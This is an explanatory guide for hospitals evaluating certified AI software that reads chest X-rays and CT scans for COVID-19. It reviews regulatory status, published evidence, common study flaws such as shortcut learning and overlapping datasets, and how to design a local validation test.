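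Behold.ai obtained its CE mark for red dot as software that recognises normal X-rays, but promoted it as a way to speed up the detection of suspected COVID-19. Walter reports in *AI specialists gain CE mark approval for chest x-ray solution* that the company's chief medical officer said hospitals could automatically accept a confident "normal" as being as accurate as a consultant's reading. That might clear a radiologist's queue, but nearly a third of the infected patients in the early X-ray study had a normal first X-ray, and even a perfect version of red dot would have called them all normal. Fanni and colleagues list red dot for a third purpose, pneumothorax, so a buyer needs to see the certificate itself.

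Fanni and colleagues name COVID-19 as a target of qXR, but the Royal College's entry describes a general tool that marks suspected abnormalities. qXR stays in the "other purpose" group unless Qure.ai provides a statement of intended purpose that mentions COVID-19.

Lunit's software reached COVID-19 patients through Fujifilm's X-ray machines. According to MobiHealthNews' *Fujifilm gets Japan's nod for AI chest x-ray software*, Fujifilm built the software into mobile, portable and fixed machines to detect "COVID-19 symptoms" and tuberculosis. The software actually finds lung changes, which are not specific to COVID-19.

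The Siemens row is the least certain. The list by Schalekamp and colleagues confirms that the tool had a CE mark, but the list has a column for pneumonia and none for COVID-19, so it does not support a COVID-19 claim.

All the software Japan approved for COVID-19 pneumonia analyzes CT scans. The health ministry also approved an X-ray program, DoctorNet JLK-CRP, for detecting signs of infectious pneumonia in general, partly to prepare for a sixth wave. In the approval test, the program flagged 104 of the 106 X-rays on which radiologists saw such signs and 121 of the 191 on which they saw none.

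### Whether InferRead CT Pneumonia had a CE mark

The hardest claim to check is about Infervision's pneumonia program, one of the most widely promoted products. *Analysis software*, an undated listing on the trade site MedicalExpo, describes the program as "CE marked, NMPA approved, PMDA approved". MHLW recorded that Infervision applied to the NMPA, the Chinese regulator, in March 2020 and was still waiting on 17 July, so "NMPA approved" was false until March 2021.

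The European claim appears to conflict with a database of COVID-19 tests run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The database's entry for *InferRead CT Pneumonia*, last updated in December 2022, has "No" under CE marking and "In development" under commercial status.

That database was a poor place to look for CT software because it covers in vitro diagnostics, which examine samples such as swabs or blood outside the body. The JRC filed InferRead as an "Other" type of assay, on a form that also has a field for whether the product is on the EU's list of rapid antigen tests. The "No" may therefore mean only that InferRead had no mark as a laboratory test, which would not be expected of CT software. "In development" was wrong in any case, since Japan had approved the program two and a half years earlier.

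Better evidence comes from *InferRead® CT Pneumonia*, a record on BEUDAMED, which appears to be an unofficial copy of the EU's device database. The record lists the program in class IIa under the old directive, with certificate CE 703557 from the Dutch arm of BSI, a notified body. Schalekamp and colleagues also list the program as CE-marked, so Infervision very probably had a mark for it.

It is much less clear whether the mark covered finding COVID-19. The record describes software that receives, archives, processes and displays images, and mentions pneumonia only in the product's name. It lists the certificate as expired, although the EU's 2023 extension can keep some products with directive certificates legally on sale. The copy isn't entirely reliable either, since a related page lists a "similar device" named "[TEST ENTRY]-1". A hospital could check the certificate number with BSI and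 ask Infervision for the intended purpose it covered.

### Early use in China and Japan

According to Infervision, Tongji Hospital in Wuhan and the Third People's Hospital of Shenzhen were using its software by February 2020. AuntMinnie's *Infervision launches AI software to detect coronavirus* reports that hospitals short of resources used the software to screen suspected patients before further diagnosis. Infervision did not apply for Chinese approval until the next month. In Imaging Technology News (2020), the company also said that patients needed a CT room for only a few minutes, about a fifth of the time needed in Western countries. The software can hardly account for the whole difference, because it starts work only after the scan is complete.

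The Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center described its experience with a rival program from Yitu Healthcare on its WeChat account on 4 February, according to AuntMinnie's *Chinese company develops AI for COVID-19*. The program graded the severity of pneumonia from the shape, extent and density of the abnormal areas.

Alibaba's CT system had the highest reported use. City Express' *AliHealth's AI System Adopted in Japan* (2020) said it had been used in over 160 hospitals and on more than 340,000 cases by 7 April 2020, to diagnose suspected patients and track treatment in confirmed ones. The newspaper did not explain who had counted them. China had officially reported about 82,000 confirmed infections by then, so most of the 340,000 must have been scans of uninfected people, repeat scans or infections missing from the official count. The figure therefore measures how much the system was used,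 not how many COVID-19 patients it identified.

In Japan, M3 and St. Marianna University School of Medicine Hospital announced a free service on 30 March 2020 to help other hospitals read suspected patients' CT scans remotely, with Alibaba as a partner. KrASIA's *Alibaba’s AI helps detect coronavirus pneumonia within a minute* described M3's system as still awaiting the ministry's approval, but MIC Medical did not apply for approval until 2 June. Ikenoue and colleagues write that Ali-M3 was a research tool that no authority had approved when their study began.

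After the approval, M3 used money from Sony's COVID-19 relief fund to help pay for its free offer of Ali-M3 to 100 medical sites. Companies often publish only the size of an offer like this. To measure uptake, a buyer would need the number of sites that installed the program and the number of scans it read.

Other Japanese products have named users, though not independent ones. On Canon's website, Ohno (大野) gives Fujita Health University's account in *「COVID-19肺炎解析ソフトウェアSCO-PA01 (COVID-19 Analysis)」の開発経緯と使用経験* ("Development of and experience with SCO-PA01"). The university took in 128 infected passengers without symptoms and their companions from the cruise ship Diamond Princess in February and March 2020. *Newly Launched COVID -19 Pneumonia Image Analysis Program* (Gopinath, 2021) reports that Fujifilm India announced a partnership in October 2021 with Sakra World Hospital in Bengaluru,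 where doctors would use Fujifilm's program to help diagnose COVID-19 pneumonia. Japan's approval has no legal force in India, so the hospital needed to ask about Indian permission separately.

### Public money and free software in Europe

The European Commission paid for one year of CT software in ten hospitals across Belgium, Estonia, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Spain and Sweden. According to its article *Using AI to fast and effectively diagnose COVID-19 in hospitals*, the program would look for ground-glass opacities in the CT scans of patients who came in for any reason, such as chest pain or a tumour. It would alert radiologists within a minute so that they could read suspicious scans first. It would also compare a patient's old and new scans. The Commission did not name the product.

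InferVision (2021) later named itself as the supplier. It dated the work from April 2020, announced that the Commission had extended the contract, and claimed that hospitals in all nine countries "reported strong benefits", but gave no figures. The company said the selection criteria were technical excellence and maturity, speed of supply, and a feasible installation plan. A product could meet all three without being tested on European patients. The purchase also makes the JRC's "In development" look even stranger, because another part of the Commission had been paying to install the program.

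Some European hospitals could get software that was openly experimental. Physics World's *Europe seeks to harness power of AI in COVID-19 crisis* describes a CT model that its developers planned to give to participating hospitals for free as a "research solution". Imaging Technology News' *Dutch companies offer free innovative COVID-19 AI software* reports that Thirona also offered its CAD4COVID programs for free, partly out of concern for countries with weak health systems. In May 2020, Radboudumc suggested using the X-ray version for triage where no radiologist was available. These offers and proposals do not establish how many clinics used the programs.

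Icolung has the best usage figures of any product here. *AI-based chest CT analysis enabling rapid COVID diagnosis and prognosis*, a report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, covers the EU-funded project that developed icolung until February 2023. The project counted over 180 clinical centres in 27 countries and 58,079 scans in routine care. The software ran in the cloud, so its operators could count scans directly, but they could less easily tell whether a doctor read the result or acted on it.

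The report also describes the 58,079 as COVID-19 patients, which can't be right. In the project's research collection, 2,296 of 8,852 patients (26%) had COVID-19. If the share was similar in routine care, icolung analysed about 15,000 scans of infected people.

It spread more slowly than its promoters had hoped. An earlier account, King's College London's *School researchers contribute to initiative for AI lung scan analysis*, reported more than 75 hospitals and 35,000 scans, with a free roll-out to 800 hospitals under way. The project ended with fewer than 200 hospitals. That was more than double the earlier count, but the number of scans had risen by only two-thirds.

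In BioSpace's *FDA permits use of icometrix's AI-based quantification for chest CT in COVID-19*, Johan de Mey, head of radiology at UZ Brussel, reported that his department had used icolung since its CE mark and that the percentage of affected lung was important in triage. UZ Brussel had helped develop icolung. This use fits the CE mark, which covered assessing lung involvement. In 2023 the project was still waiting for a CE mark for diagnostic support and for its models that predict patient outcomes.

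The project installed versions 5 to 9 and sent new versions to hospitals automatically through the cloud. According to its report, versions up to 7, except version 6, had a CE mark. Some installations of the other versions may have been tests, but a hospital that had checked the mark for version 5 could have been running a different version a few months later without installing anything.

### Named hospitals in the United Kingdom and the United States

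British records are more precise about place but give little information about use during the pandemic. The Royal College's register lists qXR at United Lincolnshire Hospitals Trust, as a research deployment on the live image archive, and at University Hospitals of Leicester from 31 July 2023. Both entries concern a general chest X-ray tool, and by the Leicester date hospitals no longer needed X-rays as a substitute for scarce PCR tests. A vendor could truthfully name both trusts as users of a product it once promoted for COVID-19, and a hurried buyer might wrongly conclude that they had used it for that purpose.

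American use is harder to count because, without notifications from companies, the FDA could not readily tell how many hospitals were involved. The BioSpace headline credited the FDA with permitting icolung, much as the press had done with Aidoc's product, but "permits" may refer to the FDA's general enforcement policy, which tolerated changes such as adding lung measurements. A buyer could check by asking icometrix for a clearance letter or, if there is none, which cleared product it had modified. The announcement also quoted Lawrence Tanenbaum of RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres, on what AI should do for radiologists, but he endorsed the idea without describing RadNet's patients.

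### What became of the products after 2022

Companies publicise launches far more readily than withdrawals, and a register can still list a product after it is no longer sold. The BEUDAMED record for InferRead CT Pneumonia still gives its status as "On The Market", although the certificate listed there has expired.

In Europe the program seems to have continued under a broader name. BEUDAMED lists *InferRead® CT Rapid Triage* as a class IIb product under the MDR, available in Germany and Italy. Its description still uses the name InferRead CT Pneumonia and covers flagging suspected pneumonia in the reading list, measuring lesions and following them over time, but does not mention COVID-19. The record has no certificate or notified body, although class IIb requires both, so a hospital should ask for the certificate number before buying.

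The InferRead name could also mislead a buyer, because the FDA clearance from May 2025 is for Infervision's InferRead Lung CT.AI, not for its pneumonia program, InferRead CT Pneumonia.AI. Infervision registered a study in 2021 to measure how well the pneumonia program identified scans with pneumonia, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Performance Study for InferRead CT Pneumonia.AI* lists the study's status as unknown.

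General chest products stayed on the market more easily because they did not depend on COVID-19. Imaging Technology News' *Qure.ai Awarded EU MDR Certification* (2023) reports that Qure.ai obtained class IIb certification in February 2023. Lunit (2025) was still selling INSIGHT CXR as a CE-certified product in October 2025. SenseTime's chest X-ray program is also on the European market, but BEUDAMED's *SYSTEMS FOR DIRECT DIGITAL RADIOLOGY (DR)* lists SenseCare Smart Health Technology as the manufacturer. A hospital that bought SenseCare-Lung Pro from SenseTime in 2020 should check which company is now responsible for it.

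Products built only for COVID-19 had fewer other uses. CAD4COVID-XRay was still in the 2023 list by Fanni and colleagues. When icolung's project ended that year, its developers promised to keep the software free and were looking for other diseases the code could be used for. According to CORDIS's *AI software for the automated detection of covid-19 infection on chest CT*, Aidence received EU funding from April 2020 to June 2021 for a program to diagnose COVID-19 on CT. Three months after the funding ended, its only product in the list by Schalekamp and colleagues was the lung-nodule program Veye Chest.

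Dedicated COVID-19 software has lasted longest in Japan. Fujifilm started selling its program on 15 June 2021, according to Fuji Addict's *New release of “COVID-19 Pneumonia Image Analysis Program”*. The October 2025 label allows it to run on Windows Server 2025, so Fujifilm was still maintaining it then, and the program was still in the company's range in April 2026. Fujitsu revised its label in May 2024. Ali-M3 is harder to trace. The label with its approval data is the first edition, from July 2020, and a hospital that still has the program should ask M3 whether there is a later one.

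## Finding and checking the published studies of a certified tool

Most of the evidence behind a European certificate is confidential, so a buyer usually has to look for journal articles about the tool. These are harder to find when a product has changed its name. Aidence's Veye Chest became Veye Lung Nodules and then Saige Lung, now sold by DeepHealth. A search for the newest name can miss studies that use the older names.

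Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for articles on 173 CE-marked AI products. Their method also works for a single product:

1. List the current and former names of the product and the company.
2. Search PubMed, the US government's free index of medical journals, for any of these names. If the company makes many products, add the body part or disease. For Infervision, the researchers searched for the company or InferRead together with tuberculosis, chest, pneumonia or lung.
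3. Look for more articles on the company's website and in the Health AI Register, an online product catalogue.
4. Keep an article if it reports original research and names the product or company in its methods or results. Write down the software version.

The researchers found 147 of their 421 new articles in the third step, so a PubMed search alone would have missed about a third of them. These are their results up to March 2023 for companies that sold or promoted a tool for COVID-19.

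| Company | Tool | PubMed results | Articles kept from PubMed | Articles added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | INSIGHT CXR | 21 | 18 | 11 |
| Delft Imaging, formerly Thirona | CAD4COVID-XRay | 33 | 15 | 0 |
| Infervision | InferRead CT Pneumonia | 47 | 9 | 5 |
| Siemens Healthineers | AI-Rad Companion | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Qure.ai | qXR | 41 | 9 | 2 |
| icometrix | icolung | 153 | 6 | 0 |
| behold.ai | red dot | 19 | 2 | 0 |
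| SenseTime | SenseCare-Lung Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts leave out articles that an earlier survey had already included, and they cover each company's other products. Icometrix mainly makes software for brain scans, so perhaps few or none of its six articles are about icolung. Delft Imaging's 15 may include studies of its tuberculosis program. If a vendor cites 29 peer-reviewed papers, the buyer should ask how many tested this product on patients with suspected COVID-19.

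A search by name also misses articles that don't give one. The Fujifilm-sponsored study of patients from 11 Japanese hospitals is an example.

### The ladder of evidence

Radiology researchers sort studies by the question they answer, using a scale that Fryback and Thornbury devised in 1991 for medical imaging. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scale for AI and split its lowest level in two. The last column gives examples for COVID-19 software.

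| Level | What the study tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, technical | Whether the program works reliably | Comparing its results on two scans of the same patient an hour apart |
| 1, clinical | Whether its output could be useful | Comparing its percentage of affected lung with radiologists' scores |
| 2 | How accurate the program is on its own | Measuring sensitivity and specificity against PCR |
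| 3 | Whether it improves the diagnosis | Having radiologists read the same scans with and without it |
| 4 | Whether it changes decisions about care | Counting how often doctors change the treatment or order another scan |
| 5 | Whether patients do better | Comparing deaths or days on a ventilator |
| 6 | Whether the benefit to society justifies the cost | Calculating the cost of each extra year of life, adjusted for its quality |

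EU guidance asks a software manufacturer to show three things, which correspond roughly to levels 1 and 2. All the Japanese approval tests were at level 2. A good result at level 2 doesn't guarantee a good result at level 3, because a program can agree closely with PCR and still add nothing if radiologists would have spotted the same pneumonias without it.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues don't think every product needs the highest level of evidence. They argue that if software takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take, proof of accuracy may be enough, and further trials could mainly raise the price. That argument is fair for a program that outlines abnormal lung, but weaker for triage software, because its value depends entirely on what staff do after it flags an image.

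The ladder doesn't measure a study's quality or its result. A badly designed study of deaths is still at level 5, and so is a study in which the program made no difference. The phrase "level 5 evidence" in an advertisement therefore doesn't mean that the program worked.

### How much evidence CE-marked products have

In a 2021 survey, van Leeuwen and colleagues listed 100 radiology AI products from 54 companies, all CE-marked by April 2020. They found no peer-reviewed articles on 64 of the products and 237 articles on the other 36. Eighteen products had at least one article at level 3 or above. At least 32 of the 100 were class I devices, which no notified body had to check.

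Antonissen and colleagues repeated the analysis for products on the market in March 2023. By then the share of products without an article had fallen from 64% to 34%, and the share with an article at level 3 or above had risen from 18% to 31%. But the new articles covered much the same questions as the old ones. An article can count at more than one level, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

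| Level | Articles in the first survey (237) | Articles added in the second (421) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 (23%) | 128 (30%) |
| 2 | 153 (65%) | 241 (57%) |
| 3 | 37 (16%) | 67 (16%) |
| 4 | 14 (6%) | 28 (7%) |
| 5 | 9 (4%) | 10 (2%) |
| 6 | 4 (2%) | 9 (2%) |

The second survey thus added ten articles on patient outcomes for 173 products. (Anyone comparing the two publications will notice that the 2021 survey reports 64 articles at level 3 or above, while the update gives 53 for the same year. The figures for levels 3 to 6 add up to 64, so the original probably counted some articles twice.)

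Companies were involved in about half of the research. In both surveys, an article counted as independent if the company had neither funded it nor supplied an author. This was true of 49% of articles in the first survey and 45% of the new ones in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company's involvement doesn't make a result wrong, as the unfavourable Fujifilm-sponsored study shows, but a buyer should look for at least one independent article.

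Most studies used stored scans. Only 16% of the new articles were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data, and 11% used data from more than one country. The share of studies with data from several hospitals rose from 30% to 41%.

Products usually went on sale before evidence about them was published. Of the 85 products in both surveys, 39% had an article in 2020 and 81% had one in 2023. The researchers had dropped products that companies no longer sold, but this explains little of the rise, because 36% of the original 100 had an article in 2020. A three-year wait for evidence could be longer than the useful life of a COVID-19 tool that a hospital bought to cover a shortage of PCR tests.

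Neither survey examined COVID-19 tools separately, although both included InferRead CT Pneumonia. For the 2021 survey, the researchers collected certificates or declarations of conformity to verify CE status, so its inclusion of InferRead is further evidence that the tool had a CE mark. Several of the researchers work at Radboud university medical center, which helped develop CAD4COVID-CT, but this seems unlikely to have biased them towards finding so little evidence.

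### How much evidence FDA-cleared devices have

American surveys mostly use the summaries the FDA publishes when it authorises a device. For *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (2025), Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu read the documents for 717 radiology AI devices that the agency had authorised by June 2024.

| Testing described in the documents | Devices out of 717 |
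|---|---|
| Clinical testing | 208 (29%) |
| Testing with a person using the device | 56 (8%) |
| Prospective testing | 33 (5%) |
| All of these | 6 (1%) |

The researchers acknowledge that a company may have done more than its summary describes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices from all branches of medicine. Of these, 53% had a summary with at least some details of the study's design, and 47% had one that gave the number of patients or scans. Six devices had a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment or tool. Only 31 summaries described the patients' demographic characteristics, so buyers often can't tell whether a device's test patients resembled their own.

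*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Three of the 34 had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival, and another 28 used accuracy or a similar substitute. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

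The title overstates the finding. Abulibdeh and colleagues took the trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed a trial that a hospital began after clearance. The European surveys suggest that such studies exist. They found 19 articles on patient outcomes, and about half of the 100 products in the 2021 survey also had FDA clearance. Some of those articles probably concern devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted as untested. Patient-outcome studies are still rare, but more common than three in 1,357.

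None of these surveys covers the changes companies made under the FDA's 2020 enforcement policy, such as CuraCloud's COVID-19 version of its head-scan software.

A language model can save some of the time it takes to read FDA summaries. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* compared a model's answers with human readings of the summaries for 130 AI devices. The model matched the human readings on whether a test was prospective for 97% of devices, and on the number of test sites for 82%. A buyer who uses a language model should check the number of sites by hand.

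### Why reviews of research models don't settle the matter

The best-known criticism of COVID-19 imaging AI concerns models in research papers, not certified products. The most quoted verdict comes from *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, which Roberts, Driggs and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2020 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. The counts below are from the preprint.

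The reviewers searched for papers from January to 3 October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant full text | 319 |
| Methods documented well enough to review | 61 |

The reviewers judged that none of the models in the 61 papers was of potential clinical use. They found a high risk of bias in at least one respect in 54 papers, meaning that the way the researchers chose patients, defined the disease or analysed the data could have distorted the result. In the other seven, the risk was unclear in at least one respect. In 47 papers, the researchers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data.

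The drop from 319 papers to 61 reflects poor reporting more than poor performance. Roberts and colleagues excluded a deep-learning paper if it lacked even one of eight details needed to reproduce the work, such as how the researchers had prepared the images. The excluded papers included some from *Radiology* and *Cell*. The reviewers pointed out that exclusion was not a judgement on a model's quality. A model that nobody can reproduce may work well, but outsiders can't check it.

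Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) published a broader living review in the *BMJ*, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which they updated as new studies appeared. By July 2020, they had assessed 232 models and validations, including 75 that diagnosed the disease from medical images. They rated the risk of bias as high for 226 and unclear for the other six. For 73% of the imaging models, the data came from studies with an unsuitable or unclear design.

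Wynants and colleagues stopped assessing diagnostic models after that because tests for the virus had become widely available. The total rose to 731 models and validations in their final version, from 2022, but the new assessments cover only the 606 that predict who will fall ill or deteriorate. Of these, 29 had a low risk of bias. Critics who cite the 2022 review against diagnostic imaging AI are therefore citing a judgement from two years earlier.

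Neither review provides much direct evidence about certified tools. Roberts and colleagues included only papers that presented a new model, and Wynants and colleagues excluded diagnostic test accuracy studies, the usual form of an independent test of a finished product. Jungmann and colleagues' test of four commercial tools wouldn't have qualified for the Roberts review, whatever its date. Some of the reviewed papers may describe early versions of products, but "none of the models" doesn't mean "none of the certified tools".

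Several of the faults in these papers also appear in the tests of certified products, so vendors can't dismiss the reviews as an academic problem. The faults come from how people collect scans and choose patients for comparison.

### When the source of a scan gives away the diagnosis

In early 2020, few hospitals had many scans of infected patients, so developers often took these from one collection and scans of uninfected patients from another. If the two collections differ in any consistent way, a program can take what researchers call a shortcut, scoring well by recognising which collection a scan came from without learning anything about the disease.

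An early version of the living review by Wynants and colleagues lists a CT program by Gozes and colleagues with a C index (here the same as the AUC) of 0.996 on outside data. The infected patients in that test were Chinese and the uninfected ones American, so the program may have recognised the country or its scanners rather than COVID-19.

Roberts and colleagues describe how another team, Maguolo and Nanni, demonstrated the problem by covering the lung area of chest X-rays and training a program on what was left. The program identified which collection an image came from with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997. It also predicted COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

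The most thorough experiments are in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). The researchers trained their own models using two sets of X-rays and the same approach as published papers.

| | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Set I | 408 images from scientific publications and websites | 112,120 images from one American hospital |
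| Set II | 1,596 images from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia |

The models trained on set I did very well on new images from set I, but lost half of their predictive performance on set II. Models trained on set II also did well on their own kind of image and badly on the other, although both parts of set II came from the same region. Simpler models did no better. The researchers also checked whether the gap might arise because the infected patients in set II had clearer lungs. The gap remained when they counted patients as infected only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on their X-rays.

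DeGrave and colleagues then examined which image features the models relied on. Maps of the most influential parts of each image sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the letters that staff place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The diaphragm and the image edges also mattered. When the researchers swapped the letters between one infected and one uninfected patient's image, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the uninfected patient's score by more than the letters had, and none lowered the infected patient's score by as much. Moving the shoulders to the top of an uninfected image, where they tended to be in the infected ones, raised the odds about 700-fold.

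These results come from models that the researchers built themselves, so they don't prove that any product reads the letters. But a certified tool can have been developed with the same weakness. Alibaba collected the infected and comparison cases for Ali-M3 separately, and the program's accuracy fell sharply on consecutive patients in Japanese hospitals.

The usual remedy is external validation, a test on patients from places that supplied no training data. DeGrave and colleagues show why a model can pass this test and still rely on a shortcut. Staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed, from front to back, and other patients standing, from back to front. A model can recognise the direction just as well in a new hospital, so if infected patients are sicker than others in both places, predicting infection from the direction works in both. It would fail on infected patients who walk in with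 mild symptoms, the ones a hospital most needs help identifying.

The best protection is a study of consecutive patients with suspected infection from the same hospitals in the same months. The hospital then no longer indicates the diagnosis, but the patient's position still might, so separate results for patients scanned in bed and standing are useful. Another good test is to run the program on scans from before the pandemic, where any COVID-19 flag must be false, as Kataoka and colleagues did with 150 scans of other lung disease.

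Shortcuts affect tools for other diseases too. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes how programs learn to find a collapsed lung by looking for the chest drain that treats it. The programs performed worse when researchers left out images with drains. This matters for triage, where the important patients are those who don't have a drain yet. Several of the X-ray products that companies promoted for COVID-19 have a collapsed lung among their certified purposes.

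### Children as the comparison group

Sixteen of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed in detail used the same set of pneumonia X-rays as their comparison group, often without mentioning that those patients were one to five years old. The COVID-19 patients were adults. Young children have smaller chests and differently shaped bones, so a program can tell the two groups apart without detecting disease in the lungs.

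A table of ages for the infected and uninfected groups makes this fault easy to detect. Of the 37 deep-learning papers in the final 61, 26 didn't describe the demographics of their training and test groups. If a vendor's study lacks such a table, the buyer should ask for one. A smaller age difference can also matter, because an older group has more heart disease and old scars, and a program can learn to associate these with infection.

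### Test images that the program has already seen

A test is fair only if the patients in it are new to the program. Early in the pandemic, researchers built public image collections by combining older ones under new names. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". The makers of one such collection did not notice that one of the sets they combined already contained another. A developer can then train a program on one collection and test it on a second without realizing that they overlap. One of the 61 papers reported an external validation on a collection that included both of the sets used to train its model.

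The same thing can happen within a single hospital's data. A chest CT has many slices, and neighbouring slices look almost identical. Suppose a developer has 100 slices from each patient and randomly puts 80% of all the slices into the training set. Nearly every patient in the test set will then also have about 80 slices in the training set, and the program can do well on the test by recognising the patient. The developer should divide the data by patient, and the article should say so.

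Companies can avoid testing a program on its own training scans more easily than academics can, since they usually know where their scans came from. China's criteria required the trial to use scans separate from the training data. The risk returns if a company updates its program by retraining it on scans from the hospitals where it ran its trial, because those scans may include the old test patients.

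### When the reference standard includes the scan

Researchers partly test a scan against itself if they also used it to decide who had COVID-19, and Roberts and colleagues found papers that did this. They add that doctors commonly diagnose other pneumonias by imaging alone, so a comparison group with those pneumonias can have the same problem even if PCR identified the COVID-19 patients.

Certified products have the same problem, as Alibaba's development cases for Ali-M3 and InferRead's first Japanese test show.

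When researchers use PCR as the reference standard, they count every disagreement with it as the program's error, so the study can't show that the program is better than PCR. A vendor that claims its software detects infections PCR misses needs other evidence, such as repeat swabs or antibody tests in the same patients.

### Healthy people as the comparison group

COVID-19 pneumonia is much easier to tell from healthy lungs than from influenza. Suppose a program wrongly flags 2% of people with healthy lungs and 40% of people with another pneumonia. Its specificity would be 94% in a study where 90% of the uninfected people are healthy and the rest have another pneumonia, but 79% on a ward where half of the uninfected patients have another pneumonia.

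In their living review, Wynants and colleagues couldn't tell for 52% of the imaging models whether the comparison patients were people a doctor would have suspected of having COVID-19. Among certified products, China's trial criteria and Fujitsu's training data left out patients with other pneumonias.

The article should list the uninfected patients' diagnoses, ideally with a separate specificity for each. If it describes the comparison group only as "non-COVID", that is a reason to distrust its main accuracy figure.

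### Thresholds, small samples and probabilities

A developer can make sensitivity and specificity look better by choosing the threshold after seeing the test results. Roberts and colleagues found that all but one of the papers reporting these figures omitted the threshold. For a certified tool, the threshold in the article should match the one in the instructions for use. If the article uses a threshold of 0.5 but the product flags at 0.1, as with Ali-M3, the hospital will not get the published accuracy.

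The number of infected patients matters more than the total number of scans. In the living review, half of the external validations had 40 or fewer patients with the disease or outcome in question. If a program finds 36 of 40 infected patients, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%, which could include both mediocre and excellent performance. Wynants and colleagues recommend at least 100 such patients, and only 21% of the validations had that many.

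If the tool reports a probability, the buyer should also look for calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated program assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them will have the disease. A program that gave every patient half the true risk would have the same AUC as an accurate one, because it would rank the patients in the same order. Only one of the image-based diagnostic models in the living review came with a calibration plot. A hospital that wants to admit every patient above a 30% risk can't use a score safely until someone has compared its predicted risks with actual outcomes.

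## Testing a certified tool on local patients

Published studies measure how one version of a tool performed on other hospitals' patients. A hospital can test the version it is being offered on its own patients' stored scans, using cases where it already knows the diagnosis. No patient's care depends on the software during this test, so the hospital can do it before signing a contract. In *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics recommends such testing even for tools with a CE mark, on local scans that were not used to develop the software.

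### Designing the test

1. Write down which patients the tool is for, what staff will do after a flag, and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. It is tempting to lower the pass mark after seeing the results.
2. Include every patient scanned for suspected COVID-19 between two dates, without leaving out difficult scans or adding healthy people.
3. Record the software version and the threshold, and ask the vendor to hold back updates until the test is over. A hospital that wants its own threshold should choose it on one group of patients and test it on another.
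4. Use a reference standard that doesn't depend on the scan. This will usually be PCR, with a second swab for patients whose first was negative but whose doctors still suspected infection.
5. Hide the software's answers from whoever settles the diagnosis. Ask radiologists to read the same scans without seeing the PCR results or the software's answers, since a specificity of 60% is poor if they reach 90% and respectable if they reach 60% too.
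6. Have hospital staff run the software, and count the scans it fails to process.
7. Calculate separate results for each scanner, for patients with and without symptoms, and for patients with other lung diseases.

The hospital also needs enough infected patients. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, which covers software for lung cancer samples, recommends calculating the minimum number before starting and, if possible, including enough patients for each subgroup. A common formula is n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the expected sensitivity or specificity and d is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a hospital needs 139 infected patients to measure a sensitivity of about 90% and 246 uninfected patients to measure a specificity of about 80%.

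Finding 139 infected patients takes about 1,390 consecutive scans if one patient in ten is infected, and about 13,900 if one in 100 is. In a quiet period, a hospital can instead collect all its infected patients from a longer stretch and a random sample of the uninfected patients suspected of COVID-19 in the same months. This still gives fair estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The hospital has to calculate the predictive value from the real prevalence, because the sample has a higher share of infected patients than the hospital normally sees.

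Even a large test can provide little evidence about how a tool performs on a subgroup of scans. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* describes a test of Aidoc's program for spotting unsuspected blood clots in the lungs, covering 5,042 patients at Guy's and St Thomas' in London. The software found 11 cases missing from the original reports. But it flagged only five of the 542 scans from a Philips scanner, too few to show much about how well it finds clots on that machine.

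Smaller hospitals could pool their scans, as the National Health Service did in England. NHS England's *NCCID case study setting standards for testing artificial intelligence* describes how a team tested five COVID-19 models in 2021 on a national collection of chest images from more than 27 hospital trusts. For each model, the team picked images that matched the model's intended use and had not been used to train it, ran the model on a secure cloud system, and compared results by age, sex, ethnicity and scanning equipment. The team then reported the results to the organisations that had built the models. The test was run partly for hospitals, but the published account gives no accuracy figure for any of the five models, so it could not help a hospital choose between them.

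### Four commercial CT tools in Mainz and Cologne

Jungmann and colleagues followed several of these steps in their test at the university hospitals in Mainz and Cologne, and they published their counts. They assembled 500 chest CT scans, 50 of them from patients with PCR-confirmed COVID-19. Another 400 were chosen at random from all the chest CTs from 2018, and the last 50 were 2018 scans with ground glass, added to ensure enough difficult cases. The 450 comparison patients could not have been infected, because nobody had COVID-19 in 2018.

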